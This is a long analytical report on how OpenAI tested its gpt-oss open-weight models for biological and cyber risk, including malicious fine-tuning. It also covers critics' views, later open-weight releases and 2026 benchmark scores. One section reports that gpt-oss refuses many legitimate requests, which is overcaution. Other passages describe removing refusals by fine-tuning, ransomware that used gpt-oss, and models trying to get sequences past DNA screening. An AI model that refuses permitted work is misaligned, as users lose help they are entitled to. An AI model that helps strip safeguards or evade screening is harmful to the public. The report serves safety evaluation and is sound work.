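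However, OpenAI had studied ChatGPT agent more closely. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no refusals, and specialists from Signature Science examined whether it could help design new biological threats. The gpt-oss model card reports SecureBio's work but neither of these exercises. OpenAI also did not compare gpt-oss directly with ChatGPT agent. The agent had the highest ProtocolQA score in July, but in August OpenAI named o3 the best of the models it compared.

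By treating ChatGPT agent as High, OpenAI committed itself to safeguards that it could operate on its own servers. OpenAI reported taking the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5, when it launched that model two days after gpt-oss. If it had treated gpt-oss as High, it would probably have had to abandon the release. That made the precaution much harder to take for gpt-oss, but also more valuable, because OpenAI could not reverse the release.

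OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was investing in laboratory studies of whether its models helped novices succeed at harmless stand-in tasks. It reported no such study of gpt-oss, though a direct measurement would have helped. The evidence it did publish suggests that gpt-oss-120b was probably below OpenAI's High capability threshold, but the company had been more cautious in July with a product it could control.

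### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, and concluded from two comparisons that it would not. In the model card's introduction, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with ordinary versions of rival open-weight models. On most tests, at least one rival came close. Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss, without a browser, with the same rivals. On most tests, at least one rival scored at or near its level.

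The comparison with the fine-tuned version is the more demanding, because it sets the worst case for gpt-oss against models that nobody had tried to make dangerous. The study reports these results:

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | No clear difference from R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking |
| Tacit knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 |
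| ProtocolQA | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Significantly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About three to five points better than R1-0528 with browsing; the other two not tested |

Counting tests makes the result look more reassuring than it is. gpt-oss had its clearest lead on TroubleshootingBench, where the released version was significantly ahead even before malicious fine-tuning. That test measures practical troubleshooting, and OpenAI cited weakness in this skill as the main reason gpt-oss stayed below High. The result suggests that OpenAI was giving attackers a better open-weight model in the area where they most needed help, though the model was still well below expert level. Mowshowitz thought one of OpenAI's charts showed a potentially substantial jump over existing open-weight models.

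OpenAI did not test the rival models under the same conditions as its own. It did not maliciously fine-tune them, and in its own tests it ran them without a browser and used jailbreaks to get around their refusals. SecureBio did test R1-0528 with browsing, but OpenAI had doubts about the software. To estimate roughly what browsing might add, Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search tool apparently built on DeepSeek's R1.

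These choices understate what an attacker could get from the rival models, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. This strengthens the marginal-risk argument, because gpt-oss would probably have had a smaller lead if its rivals had been given the same training and tools. On tacit knowledge, for example, a browser raised the score of gpt-oss without refusals by eight points. Kimi K2 was already level with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so a similar gain would have put it clearly ahead.

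The same bias matters for absolute risk, because if the rival models were more dangerous than their scores indicated, open-weight models as a group were closer to the High threshold than OpenAI had measured. OpenAI could reasonably say that gpt-oss added little to this danger, but it had not established how large the danger was.

Test scores also do not measure how easy a model is to use. Mowshowitz pointed out that gpt-oss is much faster, cheaper and easier to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. The Qwen model in the comparison probably had 235 billion weights and used 22 billion at a time, more than four times as many as gpt-oss-120b uses. An attacker with one suitable processor might be able to run and fine-tune gpt-oss but not the larger models. Mowshowitz was unsure whether this mattered for malicious use, and a well-funded group could afford any of these models. Wallace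 and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors their scores do not measure.

### How the comparison changed during the delay

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they were released in July. Its conclusion in the model card relies heavily on these two newer models. SecureBio had found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than R1-0528, but OpenAI then reported that Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking had caught up with it.

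OpenAI would have had a weaker case for release if it had launched in the week of 14 July. It could have said that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was somewhat better than the best open-weight model SecureBio had tested, and that Kimi K2, released a few days earlier, might be as good as gpt-oss. By August it could say that no single open-weight model was consistently the best in biology.

The study's results suggest that the newcomers made less difference than this implies. On the long-form questions, gpt-oss was already level with R1-0528. On ProtocolQA, Wallace and colleagues name R1-0528, the oldest of the three rivals, as coming close. No rival caught up on TroubleshootingBench. Of these four tests, only the tacit knowledge test, where Kimi K2 was the closest match, gives a clear sign that a newcomer closed a gap. SecureBio never ran its own four tests on the newcomers, so nobody knows whether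 those models would have erased the lead of three to five points.

The marginal-risk case grew modestly stronger during the delay because Moonshot and Alibaba had released more capable models that attackers could download, not because gpt-oss had become safer. This is a legitimate reason to worry less about a release, but it also lets a developer improve its marginal-risk case just by waiting. If rivals keep publishing better models, almost any model will eventually add little to what is available, however dangerous it is.

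OpenAI did not strictly need this argument, because its framework requires no special safeguards for a model below High, whatever competitors have done. If the SAG had rated gpt-oss High, the comparison with rivals could hardly have justified the release. OpenAI may relax its requirements only if it remains more protective than the other developer, and it is hard to see how one set of freely downloadable weights could be much more protected than another.

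Mowshowitz approved of using an absolute limit and a relative one together, provided that exceeding either would have stopped the release. OpenAI did not say whether exceeding either would have done so. It reported that its findings "informed" the decision, but did not state how large an advance over other open-weight models it would have considered too large.

### A series of small steps

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or even Critical capability without any single release being a clear leap, so they wrote that developers must consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

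The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored almost 11 percentage points below OpenAI's indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench. Suppose that each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the best one before it. The fourth new model would be over the threshold, even though each gain would amount to fewer than two of the test's 52 questions, too small a difference to distinguish reliably from chance.

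Uncertainty in the tests makes the problem worse. A developer that treats every difference within the margin of error as harmless can miss a real gain each time. Better tests would help, as would comparing each new model with the same older one, such as R1-0528, so that small gains add up to a difference the tests can detect. The High threshold in biology similarly uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021.

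Mowshowitz thought the release of gpt-oss was one of these steps. In his view, OpenAI had made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model and released it because it was not too much more effective than the others. This process could repeat. But he allowed that the step would matter little if Chinese developers and Meta were going to publish ever stronger models anyway. A rule against any advance would work only if developers generally accepted it.

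The harm from one small step therefore depends on how other developers respond. If they would have released the same models at the same time without gpt-oss, OpenAI added only the small difference it measured. But OpenAI is partly responsible for the steps that follow if other developers treat gpt-oss as the new standard for what is acceptable, or build on its weights, which the licence allows.

OpenAI had applied the same reasoning to its own products three weeks earlier, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High because small improvements had accumulated. With gpt-oss, it relied on the absolute limit to stop a series of small improvements. That limit can work only if OpenAI holds to it when a model comes close. Outsiders could only partly check whether it did, because the company had published an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench but not how it weighed the results of different tests.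 The limit also applies only to OpenAI, and the models that did most to change the comparison in July came from other companies.

Wallace and colleagues expected the problem to become more pressing, because even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Developers would then need new methods, they wrote, such as ways to stop people from fine-tuning a model for particular harmful tasks. They also called for more investment in society's defences against biological attacks and hacking, which would help whichever developer's model an attacker had downloaded.

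## How outside observers judged the testing after release

Some of OpenAI's critics praised how it tested gpt-oss, but not all of them thought it should have released the model. In his August 2025 review, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had acted "as responsibly as one could in practice expect" but that the release was a "huge mistake". He wrote only one sentence about the delays, noting that OpenAI had delayed for a bit but had delivered.

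### Praise for testing a modified model

Mowshowitz compared OpenAI with other open-weight developers. He wrote that when Meta or DeepSeek released a model, neither visibly considered what malicious fine-tuning could do to it, and at best they quickly checked the model in its original form. He considered fine-tuning an essential part of testing an open model and wanted developers to do it with closed models too.

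Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had complained in April about missing fine-tuning tests. In posts that Mowshowitz reprinted, he too credited OpenAI with doing some fine-tuning, getting useful feedback from outsiders and disclosing which of their recommendations it had rejected, although he did not always understand its reasons. But he repeated his complaint that OpenAI had broken and then quietly dropped a commitment to test all its most advanced models this rigorously. By his account, no other leading company had made such a commitment.

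Adler's complaint also applies to some of OpenAI's hosted models, because customers can fine-tune them. *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025), part of a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, lists three versions of GPT-4.1 that customers can train on example answers and o4-mini, which they can train by reinforcement learning. OpenAI can argue that fine-tuning matters more for a model whose weights it gives away, and the danger is smaller for hosted models because OpenAI controls the fine-tuning service and can withdraw it.

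David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks from biology and AI, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have released the model as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar". He doubted that gpt-oss would be much more useful to an attacker than models already available without monitoring, but he thought those models could already enable bioterrorism. He therefore accepted OpenAI's argument about marginal risk but not the overall level of danger.

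The institute's grades are consistent with this. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* gave OpenAI a B for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and higher than the other six companies. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which all publish the weights of major models, got a D or D+. These grades cover each company's practices as a whole, so the gpt-oss tests can account for only part of OpenAI's B.

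The institute recorded "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for gpt-oss, meaning it had no safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning, and used the same words for the open models of Meta, Google, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. OpenAI had measured its model's danger more carefully than those companies had, but its weights were no harder to misuse than theirs.

### What remains when the refusals are gone

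Users found ways around gpt-oss's refusals within days of its release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, report that hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared. They cite gpt-oss as an example of how quickly people strip the protections from open models.

The appearance of modified copies is a good reason to distrust a safety case that rests on refusals. It is a much weaker objection to the malicious fine-tuning study, because Wallace and colleagues assumed that refusals would fail, removed them, and measured what the model could then do. The copies confirm that assumption and don't contradict the study's conclusion. That conclusion would be in doubt if somebody fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and it did much better than o3, or as well as human experts, on the biology tests where OpenAI's version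 fell short.

An independent experiment has tested the first half of this reasoning, that refusals are easy to remove. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) started with a version of gpt-oss-20b that their company, EdgeRunner AI, had trained for military work. They gave it 221 questions that US Army veterans had written to be realistic but likely to provoke a refusal. The military version answered 3.0% of them, the same as the original gpt-oss-20b, so ordinary specialist training had not reduced refusals.

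FitzGerald and colleagues then tried to remove the refusals, and the share of questions answered rose to 69.5%. The model's performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2% relative to its earlier scores. The modified model still refused 29% of the questions, whereas OpenAI had brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero in its own tests. But a company without OpenAI's resources had removed most of the refusals with little loss of performance on other military tasks, and it had used the smaller model, which OpenAI left out of its malicious fine-tuning.

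The military study measured how readily a model would answer, not whether it had become better at biology or hacking. Its results are not evidence that gpt-oss is above the High threshold.

A developer can respond to removable refusals by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. The UK AI Security Institute worked on this with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, removing harmful material from the training data can be more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. OpenAI had also filtered its data, but with little measurable effect. It could not have corrected this in July because a developer has to filter the data before pre-training. Three weeks of extra tests could only show how well the filter had worked.

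### Doubts about the verdict itself

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned OpenAI's conclusion more directly. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests but thought there was about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss-120b to have reached the High capability level in OpenAI's framework.

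That is a large chance of error for a decision OpenAI could not reverse. The Safety Advisory Group did not say how sure it was, and o3 was itself close to the threshold, so Greenblatt's doubt could be justified.

Greenblatt nevertheless thought that releasing the model made people safer on balance. He had explained his reasoning in June 2025 in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, where he accepted that open-weight models at about this level would lead to deaths. But he thought they could reduce larger dangers, such as humans losing control of AI, by enough to outweigh those deaths. Because the benefits were uncertain, he would not campaign for such releases. He also thought that people worried about existential risks should not campaign against them, though he expected to oppose open weights at higher capability levels.

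Greenblatt's argument depends on weighing the model's benefits against its danger, but OpenAI's High threshold takes no account of benefits. Someone who shares his estimate of the danger but rejects his estimate of the benefits would have good reason to oppose the release.

Özcan and colleagues objected instead that OpenAI judged the model against "a moving target", since rivals keep publishing better models. OpenAI could reply that it also applied the fixed High threshold, which answers that objection but not their further complaint that the company relied on its own framework and decided without outside oversight. The outside reviewers could improve the tests, but METR, for one, had a narrow remit that did not cover the release itself.

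Özcan and colleagues want common standards that become stricter as models become more capable. They suggest that developers might give the weights of the most advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. Under such a rule, a borderline result on a biology test could lead to a restricted release.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also peer-reviewed OpenAI's study, by Wallace and colleagues, and accepted it as a poster for its 2026 meeting. During the review round, someone widely circulated the names of authors and reviewers, so ICLR gave its area chairs, who make recommendations after weighing the reviews and the authors' replies, until 6 January to finish.

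Conference acceptance supports malicious fine-tuning as a useful research method. It gives weaker support to the exact scores, because OpenAI withheld the altered weights and much of the training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Acceptance also doesn't show that OpenAI should have released the model, which had been public for months by then, because a conference judges only whether research is worth presenting.

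### Complaints that gpt-oss refused too much

Many early users found the model too cautious. In one reaction that Mowshowitz collected, the pseudonymous commentator Teortaxes wrote that there was "not much in there besides SAFETY" and training aimed at science benchmarks. Another user, Sherveen Mashayekhi, entered lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get the model to identify them. It suggested other songs instead.

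Two developers with an interest in less restrictive models have measured how often the gpt-oss models refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues compared 31 public models on the veterans' questions, and gpt-oss-120b had the third-lowest answer rate. Nous Research, whose Hermes models refuse much less than most, made its own test, RefusalBench, from 166 prompts in 32 categories that often lead to refusals. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), the two gpt-oss models had the lowest scores of the 14 entries. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm and human trafficking, where refusing raises the score.

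Five models appear in both comparisons:

| Model | Veterans' questions answered (%) | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.4 | 19.1 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 51.3 |

Neither test measures how often gpt-oss would refuse an ordinary user, since both consist of requests likely to be refused. Their standard for which refusals are mistakes also differs from OpenAI's. A soldier may have a legitimate reason to ask about terrorist tactics, but gpt-oss cannot check whether the person asking is a soldier.

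Another of the military study's results is harder to defend. FitzGerald and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to write questions that military users might legitimately ask but that a model might consider unsafe, and then to filter out any about illegal activities. The same model refused 98.9% of the remaining 1,047 questions. Some were unanswerable because they mentioned invented equipment or left out necessary details, but the model should have pointed out these problems and almost never did.

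OpenAI's hosted models behave similarly on military subjects, so caution about open weights is probably not the main reason for this. GPT-5.2 answered 4.2% of the veterans' questions and GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5%. The difference between the hosted and open models was larger on RefusalBench, where GPT-5 scored 11.3, about twice as high as gpt-oss-120b. The open models were probably somewhat stricter than OpenAI's already strict standard. The changes that OpenAI listed after the outside review concerned its tests and how it reported them, so they do not suggest that the July postponement made the model refuse more.

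Mowshowitz thought the strictness made sense. He argued that people who have the weights can attack a model's defences in more ways, so a developer must either accept more irritating defences or have its defences fail early. OpenAI's published refusal scores could not show whether it had made the model too strict, because they measure how often a model avoids an unsafe answer, and a model that refused everything would score well.

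OpenAI describes the models as following its safety policies "by default", which leaves developers free to change that behavior. A company like EdgeRunner can therefore remove refusals it finds a nuisance, but so can a determined attacker. The refusals are a bigger obstacle for people who use gpt-oss through somebody else's service or lack the skill to modify it. They can also still stop the casual misusers in this group, who would give up after being turned down.

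### Disputes over usefulness and motive

Early users disagreed sharply about how good the models were. Willison praised them in a piece titled *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*. A programmer known as Taelin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found gpt-oss-120b smarter than Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen 3, while Riccardo Spagni called it "atrociously bad" compared with Kimi and Qwen.

Some of this disagreement came from how companies had set up the models. Håvard Ihle, who runs the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, measured gpt-oss-120b at 35.5% through one hosting arrangement and 40.2% through another. The smaller model's score rose from 30.0% to 35.9%. These differences were large enough to change the models' rank.

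One critic, Isopropylpod, argued that gpt-oss posed almost no risk because it was not very capable. This is an overstatement, because the model did well on OpenAI's written biology questions.

The models have thin general knowledge, and a Hugging Face commenter called phil111 accused OpenAI of deliberately leaving out popular knowledge so that the free models could not compete with ChatGPT. He noted that gpt-oss-20b scored 6.7 out of 100 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while Google's Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, which are similar in size, scored between 10 and 12.

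The low score has several possible explanations. Other commentators suspected that OpenAI had trained the models largely on text written by AI, perhaps to avoid copyright disputes or harmful content. In a description Willison quotes, OpenAI lists general knowledge as one of the training data's main subjects, along with science and coding. Whatever the reason, a model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pre-training, so the gaps are very unlikely to date from the three weeks after 11 July.

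The tests also drew suspicion. On release day, the blogger Tim Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, described OpenAI's study as an "academic" internal rationalisation for releasing the model. He summarised the study as OpenAI fine-tuning gpt-oss a few times and finding it no worse than closed models.

Kellogg's suspicion has some basis, although he left out the comparisons with human experts and other open-weight models. OpenAI had promised the model before it ran the tests, carried out most of them itself and chose what to publish. It could best have answered him by publishing its thresholds in advance instead of keeping them private. In OpenAI's favour, it gave up a planned launch week to do more testing, and it published results that weakened its case, such as its model's clear lead over other open models on TroubleshootingBench.

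Mowshowitz's own objection was mainly about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's output, rather than about biology or hacking. Because gpt-oss shows its reasoning unfiltered, rivals can get cheap training material and clues to OpenAI's methods from it. He expected Chinese companies to use it to narrow the gap with American ones, and he faulted OpenAI for not mentioning this danger in the model card.

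Altman had said that one aim of the release was for the world to build on open AI made in the United States. Mowshowitz thought this reasoning had misled OpenAI and its supporters. He acknowledged that rivals would have little reason to copy gpt-oss if it was not good enough, and Chinese developers already had strong open models. More safety tests could not have met his objection, because publishing a useful model also lets competitors learn from it.

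### PromptLock and documented misuse

Later in August 2025, the security company ESET described PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b, in *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered*. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis, but had not seen PromptLock in a real attack and thought it was a demonstration or unfinished work.

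The ransomware turned out to be an experiment by Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, and his colleagues. They built it to study whether language models could carry out such attacks, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET said in a 3 September update that the researchers had been in touch and that their prototype closely resembled its samples.

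The researchers' paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), reports laboratory tests of both gpt-oss models. The larger model refused some steps more often than the smaller one, although they had refused the veterans' questions at almost the same rate. So how much the built-in safeguards help depends heavily on the task.

PromptLock does not contradict OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss is below High in cybersecurity. The NYU researchers designed the stages of the attack themselves and ran it on machines they had prepared, so the model did not have to plan an operation or break into a defended target.

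But the experiment points to a kind of harm the High threshold was not meant to cover. An ordinary ransomware attack is far less severe than the catastrophes the framework covers, and OpenAI cannot monitor for such crimes when gpt-oss runs on someone else's machine.

Criminals have since begun using malware that relies on language models. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google's analysts have observed it in real attacks. It mentions PromptLock only as a proof of concept and does not connect gpt-oss with any of the attacks.

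## Whether later open-weight releases were tested the same way

Wallace and colleagues hoped that malicious fine-tuning would help other developers judge their own open-weight releases. By the end of 2026, researchers and at least one Chinese developer had endorsed the idea in writing, but there was little sign of companies publishing such tests.

### What other developers reported

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release. Their statement covers any frontier models that Google, Nvidia, Meta and the Chinese companies had released by then. But a company could have run such a test and kept the results private.

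In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content according to a written policy. They are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, so their release gave attackers little that gpt-oss had not already provided.

Z.AI has gone furthest towards making the test a policy. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not say whether those evaluations included malicious fine-tuning.

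This staging was safer than GPT-2's because Z.AI gave the same model to more and more people and could stop at any stage before the last.

Meta published two open-weight models in the second half of 2026. The first was Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers, released in August. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, describes biology and chemistry tests but no maliciously fine-tuned version. Meta based the cybersecurity rating on Muse Glimmer being generally weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, a larger model it had already rated. This is reasonable for the model as released, but it does not show how much more capable an attacker could make the model by fine-tuning it.

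The second model was far larger. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of the 816-billion-parameter model on 15 October. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), it is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, and Meta supplied software for fine-tuning it.

In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, Meta said that before it added safeguards, it could not rule out that this earlier, hosted model reached the company's high-risk threshold in cybersecurity or in chemistry and biology. If version 1.2 is at least as capable, a malicious fine-tuning test would be the natural way to find out how dangerous it is without safeguards. It is unclear whether Meta ran one, or whether Google, Nvidia and Moonshot did for their latest open models.

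The American company Reflection published much more detail about its first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers biological, chemical and cyber risks and includes a trial with human novices, but it doesn't describe using a maliciously fine-tuned version in those tests. The Beam model tested could still refuse requests, and it declined about 5% of the questions in one biology test.

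Reflection rated Beam "Limited" in every category of severe risk, which by its definition means that the model does not materially expand the threats beyond those from comparable open-weight models. Meta likewise argued that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because larger open models were more capable. Like OpenAI, both companies relied heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models. But OpenAI had also tried to make its model dangerous and applied a fixed limit to the result. Without such a limit, small increases in risk can accumulate from one release to the next.

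### What researchers recommend

Casper and colleagues also consider tests of modified models necessary, but they note that no standard procedure exists. A developer that chooses its own test can miss a danger, or add superficial safeguards that stop only the attacks it tries. People can also change a model without fine-tuning it, for instance by merging it with another model or editing its weights directly, and researchers have studied these methods much less.

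A full assessment needs to test both cheap and expensive attacks. Casper and colleagues report that the best safeguards last for only several hundred steps of hostile training when outside researchers attack them. Even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps might delay an attacker by minutes and cost them tens of dollars. OpenAI assumed a budget of more than a million dollars, which is the right assumption for estimating the worst case. Testing a much cheaper attack would show how many people could achieve part of what that budget allows.

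Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones, and lighter checks for one that is well behind. They also recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the post-training or the tools a model can use. OpenAI would have faced the question of whether to retest, because its researchers fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b rather than the released version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 study of open-weight releases, proposes that developers also profile likely attackers before release.

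Another recommendation is to give people limited access before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues mention one option, a fine-tuning service on the developer's own computers. They suggest that the developer would normally leave the training data unrestricted at this stage to see how people would misuse the model in practice, while it could still change its plans.

Despite these proposals, *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) found no widely adopted standard for when or how to release advanced open models. It also noted that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. A million-dollar test would be a poor use of money for the smallest.

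### A genome model and the viruses missing from its training

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners, applied hostile fine-tuning to Evo 2, an open model that learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data so that the model would not help people design dangerous ones. The researchers tested whether fine-tuning could teach the model what it had missed.

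Researchers collected the genomes of 122 harmful human viruses, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 110 of them and kept 12 for testing. They also fine-tuned a control version on viruses that infect bacteria. The control matters because any extra training on viruses might improve the model a little, whether or not those viruses are dangerous.

The first measure was perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next letter of a sequence:

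perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of letters, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses at random scores 4 because DNA has four letters.

The second measure was whether the model could recognise mutations that help SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, escape antibodies. None of the versions had been trained on that virus. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen other mutation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

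| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity, 110 training genomes | Median perplexity, 12 unseen genomes | Recognising escape mutations (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 | No better than chance |
| Control, fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | 3.73 | No better than chance |
| Fine-tuned on harmful human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The original model was barely better than guessing, so leaving out the data had worked. Fine-tuning improved predictions greatly on the genomes used for it but only slightly on 12 new ones. In the typical new genome, the probability the model gave to the correct letter rose from about 26% to 28%. Across all 12, the difference from the control was not statistically significant.

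The antibody result is better evidence that the model had learned something general, but an existing specialised tool, EVEscape, scored 0.8 on the same task, so an attacker interested only in that task would do better with EVEscape. Black and colleagues point out that a single fine-tuned genome model might be useful for many other tasks. They tested only whether the model could make predictions about sequences, not design them, and limited computing power made them shorten the DNA sequences it could read.

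Wallace and colleagues did not try training gpt-oss on the hazardous documents OpenAI had removed. The Evo 2 study tested this approach on a very different model and found that restoring a small amount of the missing data recovered a little of the missing ability. This result fits Tse and colleagues' view that filtering is among the most durable defences available but is not enough by itself.

### Biology scores in 2026

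Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High capability threshold if progress continued. OpenAI applies that threshold to its own models, so the best way to check the forecast is to see how other companies' models perform on similar tests.

Reflection ran 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, on SecureBio's four biology tests and gave a human reference score for each test. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 were among the strongest models.

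| SecureBio test | Human expert reference (%) | Kimi K3 (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0 | 59.3 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 14.0 | 47.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, without images | 21.1 | 50.5 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 (Beam) |

These large leads over specialists do not establish High capability. All 13 models, including gpt-oss-120b, beat the human reference on the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, yet OpenAI had judged gpt-oss-120b below High. Reflection did not use either of the laboratory troubleshooting tests on which gpt-oss-120b had fallen short.

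Meta tested Kimi K3 on ProtocolQA and reported a score of 81.9%. But Meta appears to have used the original multiple-choice version, which is easier than OpenAI's, so this score is not comparable with the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b's 28.2%.

Small models have also improved. Muse Glimmer scored 52.3% on the human pathogen test and 41.5% on molecular biology, both above the human reference scores, and a compressed version takes up less than 20 gigabytes. These results support the direction of the forecast, but again only for knowledge that a multiple-choice test can measure.

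Other tests required models to work as agents. In ten tasks on designing DNA fragments, three of the open models succeeded in every completed attempt. Another ten tasks tested whether a model could get hazardous sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%. Progress here is worrying because screening is one of the defences that do not depend on the model. But the models faced only the screening tools in the test, nobody ordered any DNA, and other language models graded the answers.

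Reflection's trial came closest to measuring help for novices, which is what the High threshold describes. Reflection recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. A specialist graded the plans out of 100, but nobody carried them out.

The median score was zero in both groups. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56 and accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

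That conclusion is too strong for so small a trial. The trial had no group working without AI, so it could compare the two models but not measure how much either one helped. The one high score also deserves more attention than the average, because a catastrophe would require only one successful person. The participants used models with their refusals intact, so some of the zeros may be due to refusals. A trial with an anti-refusal version would have been a better guide to the danger of publishing weights.

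### Hacking scores in 2026

The forecast has more support in cybersecurity. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in the V8 browser engine into working attacks. The best previous open-weight model had scored 24%. In a long simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

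One success in ten is weak evidence about how often Kimi K3 would succeed, since it is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. But no open or closed model in OpenAI's 2025 study had completed even an easy range without hints. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. If the four-to-seven-month estimate is roughly right, open models would have caught up with that model between June and September 2026.

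Some open-weight models had therefore probably reached roughly that level by the end of 2026, but this is an inference from an average gap, not a rating. Reflection's results are a reason for caution. On 50 challenges from the security company Irregular, the two best open models solved 31 each. No model solved more than six of the 14 hard challenges, and only one solved the single expert challenge.

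The testers did not train any of these models for harm before scoring them. A hostile developer who did so might draw out more harmful capability, though Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and few organisations could afford to fine-tune it extensively. That expense also means few outsiders could run the worst-case test if the model's developer did not.

### Clark's account of the July postponement

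In July 2026, Aidan Clark, who had led OpenAI's open-weight project, recalled that the company had delayed gpt-oss to make its built-in safeguards strong enough. Altman said at the time that the delay was for additional tests. Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI might have found a weakness in the refusals, trained the model further and tested it again.

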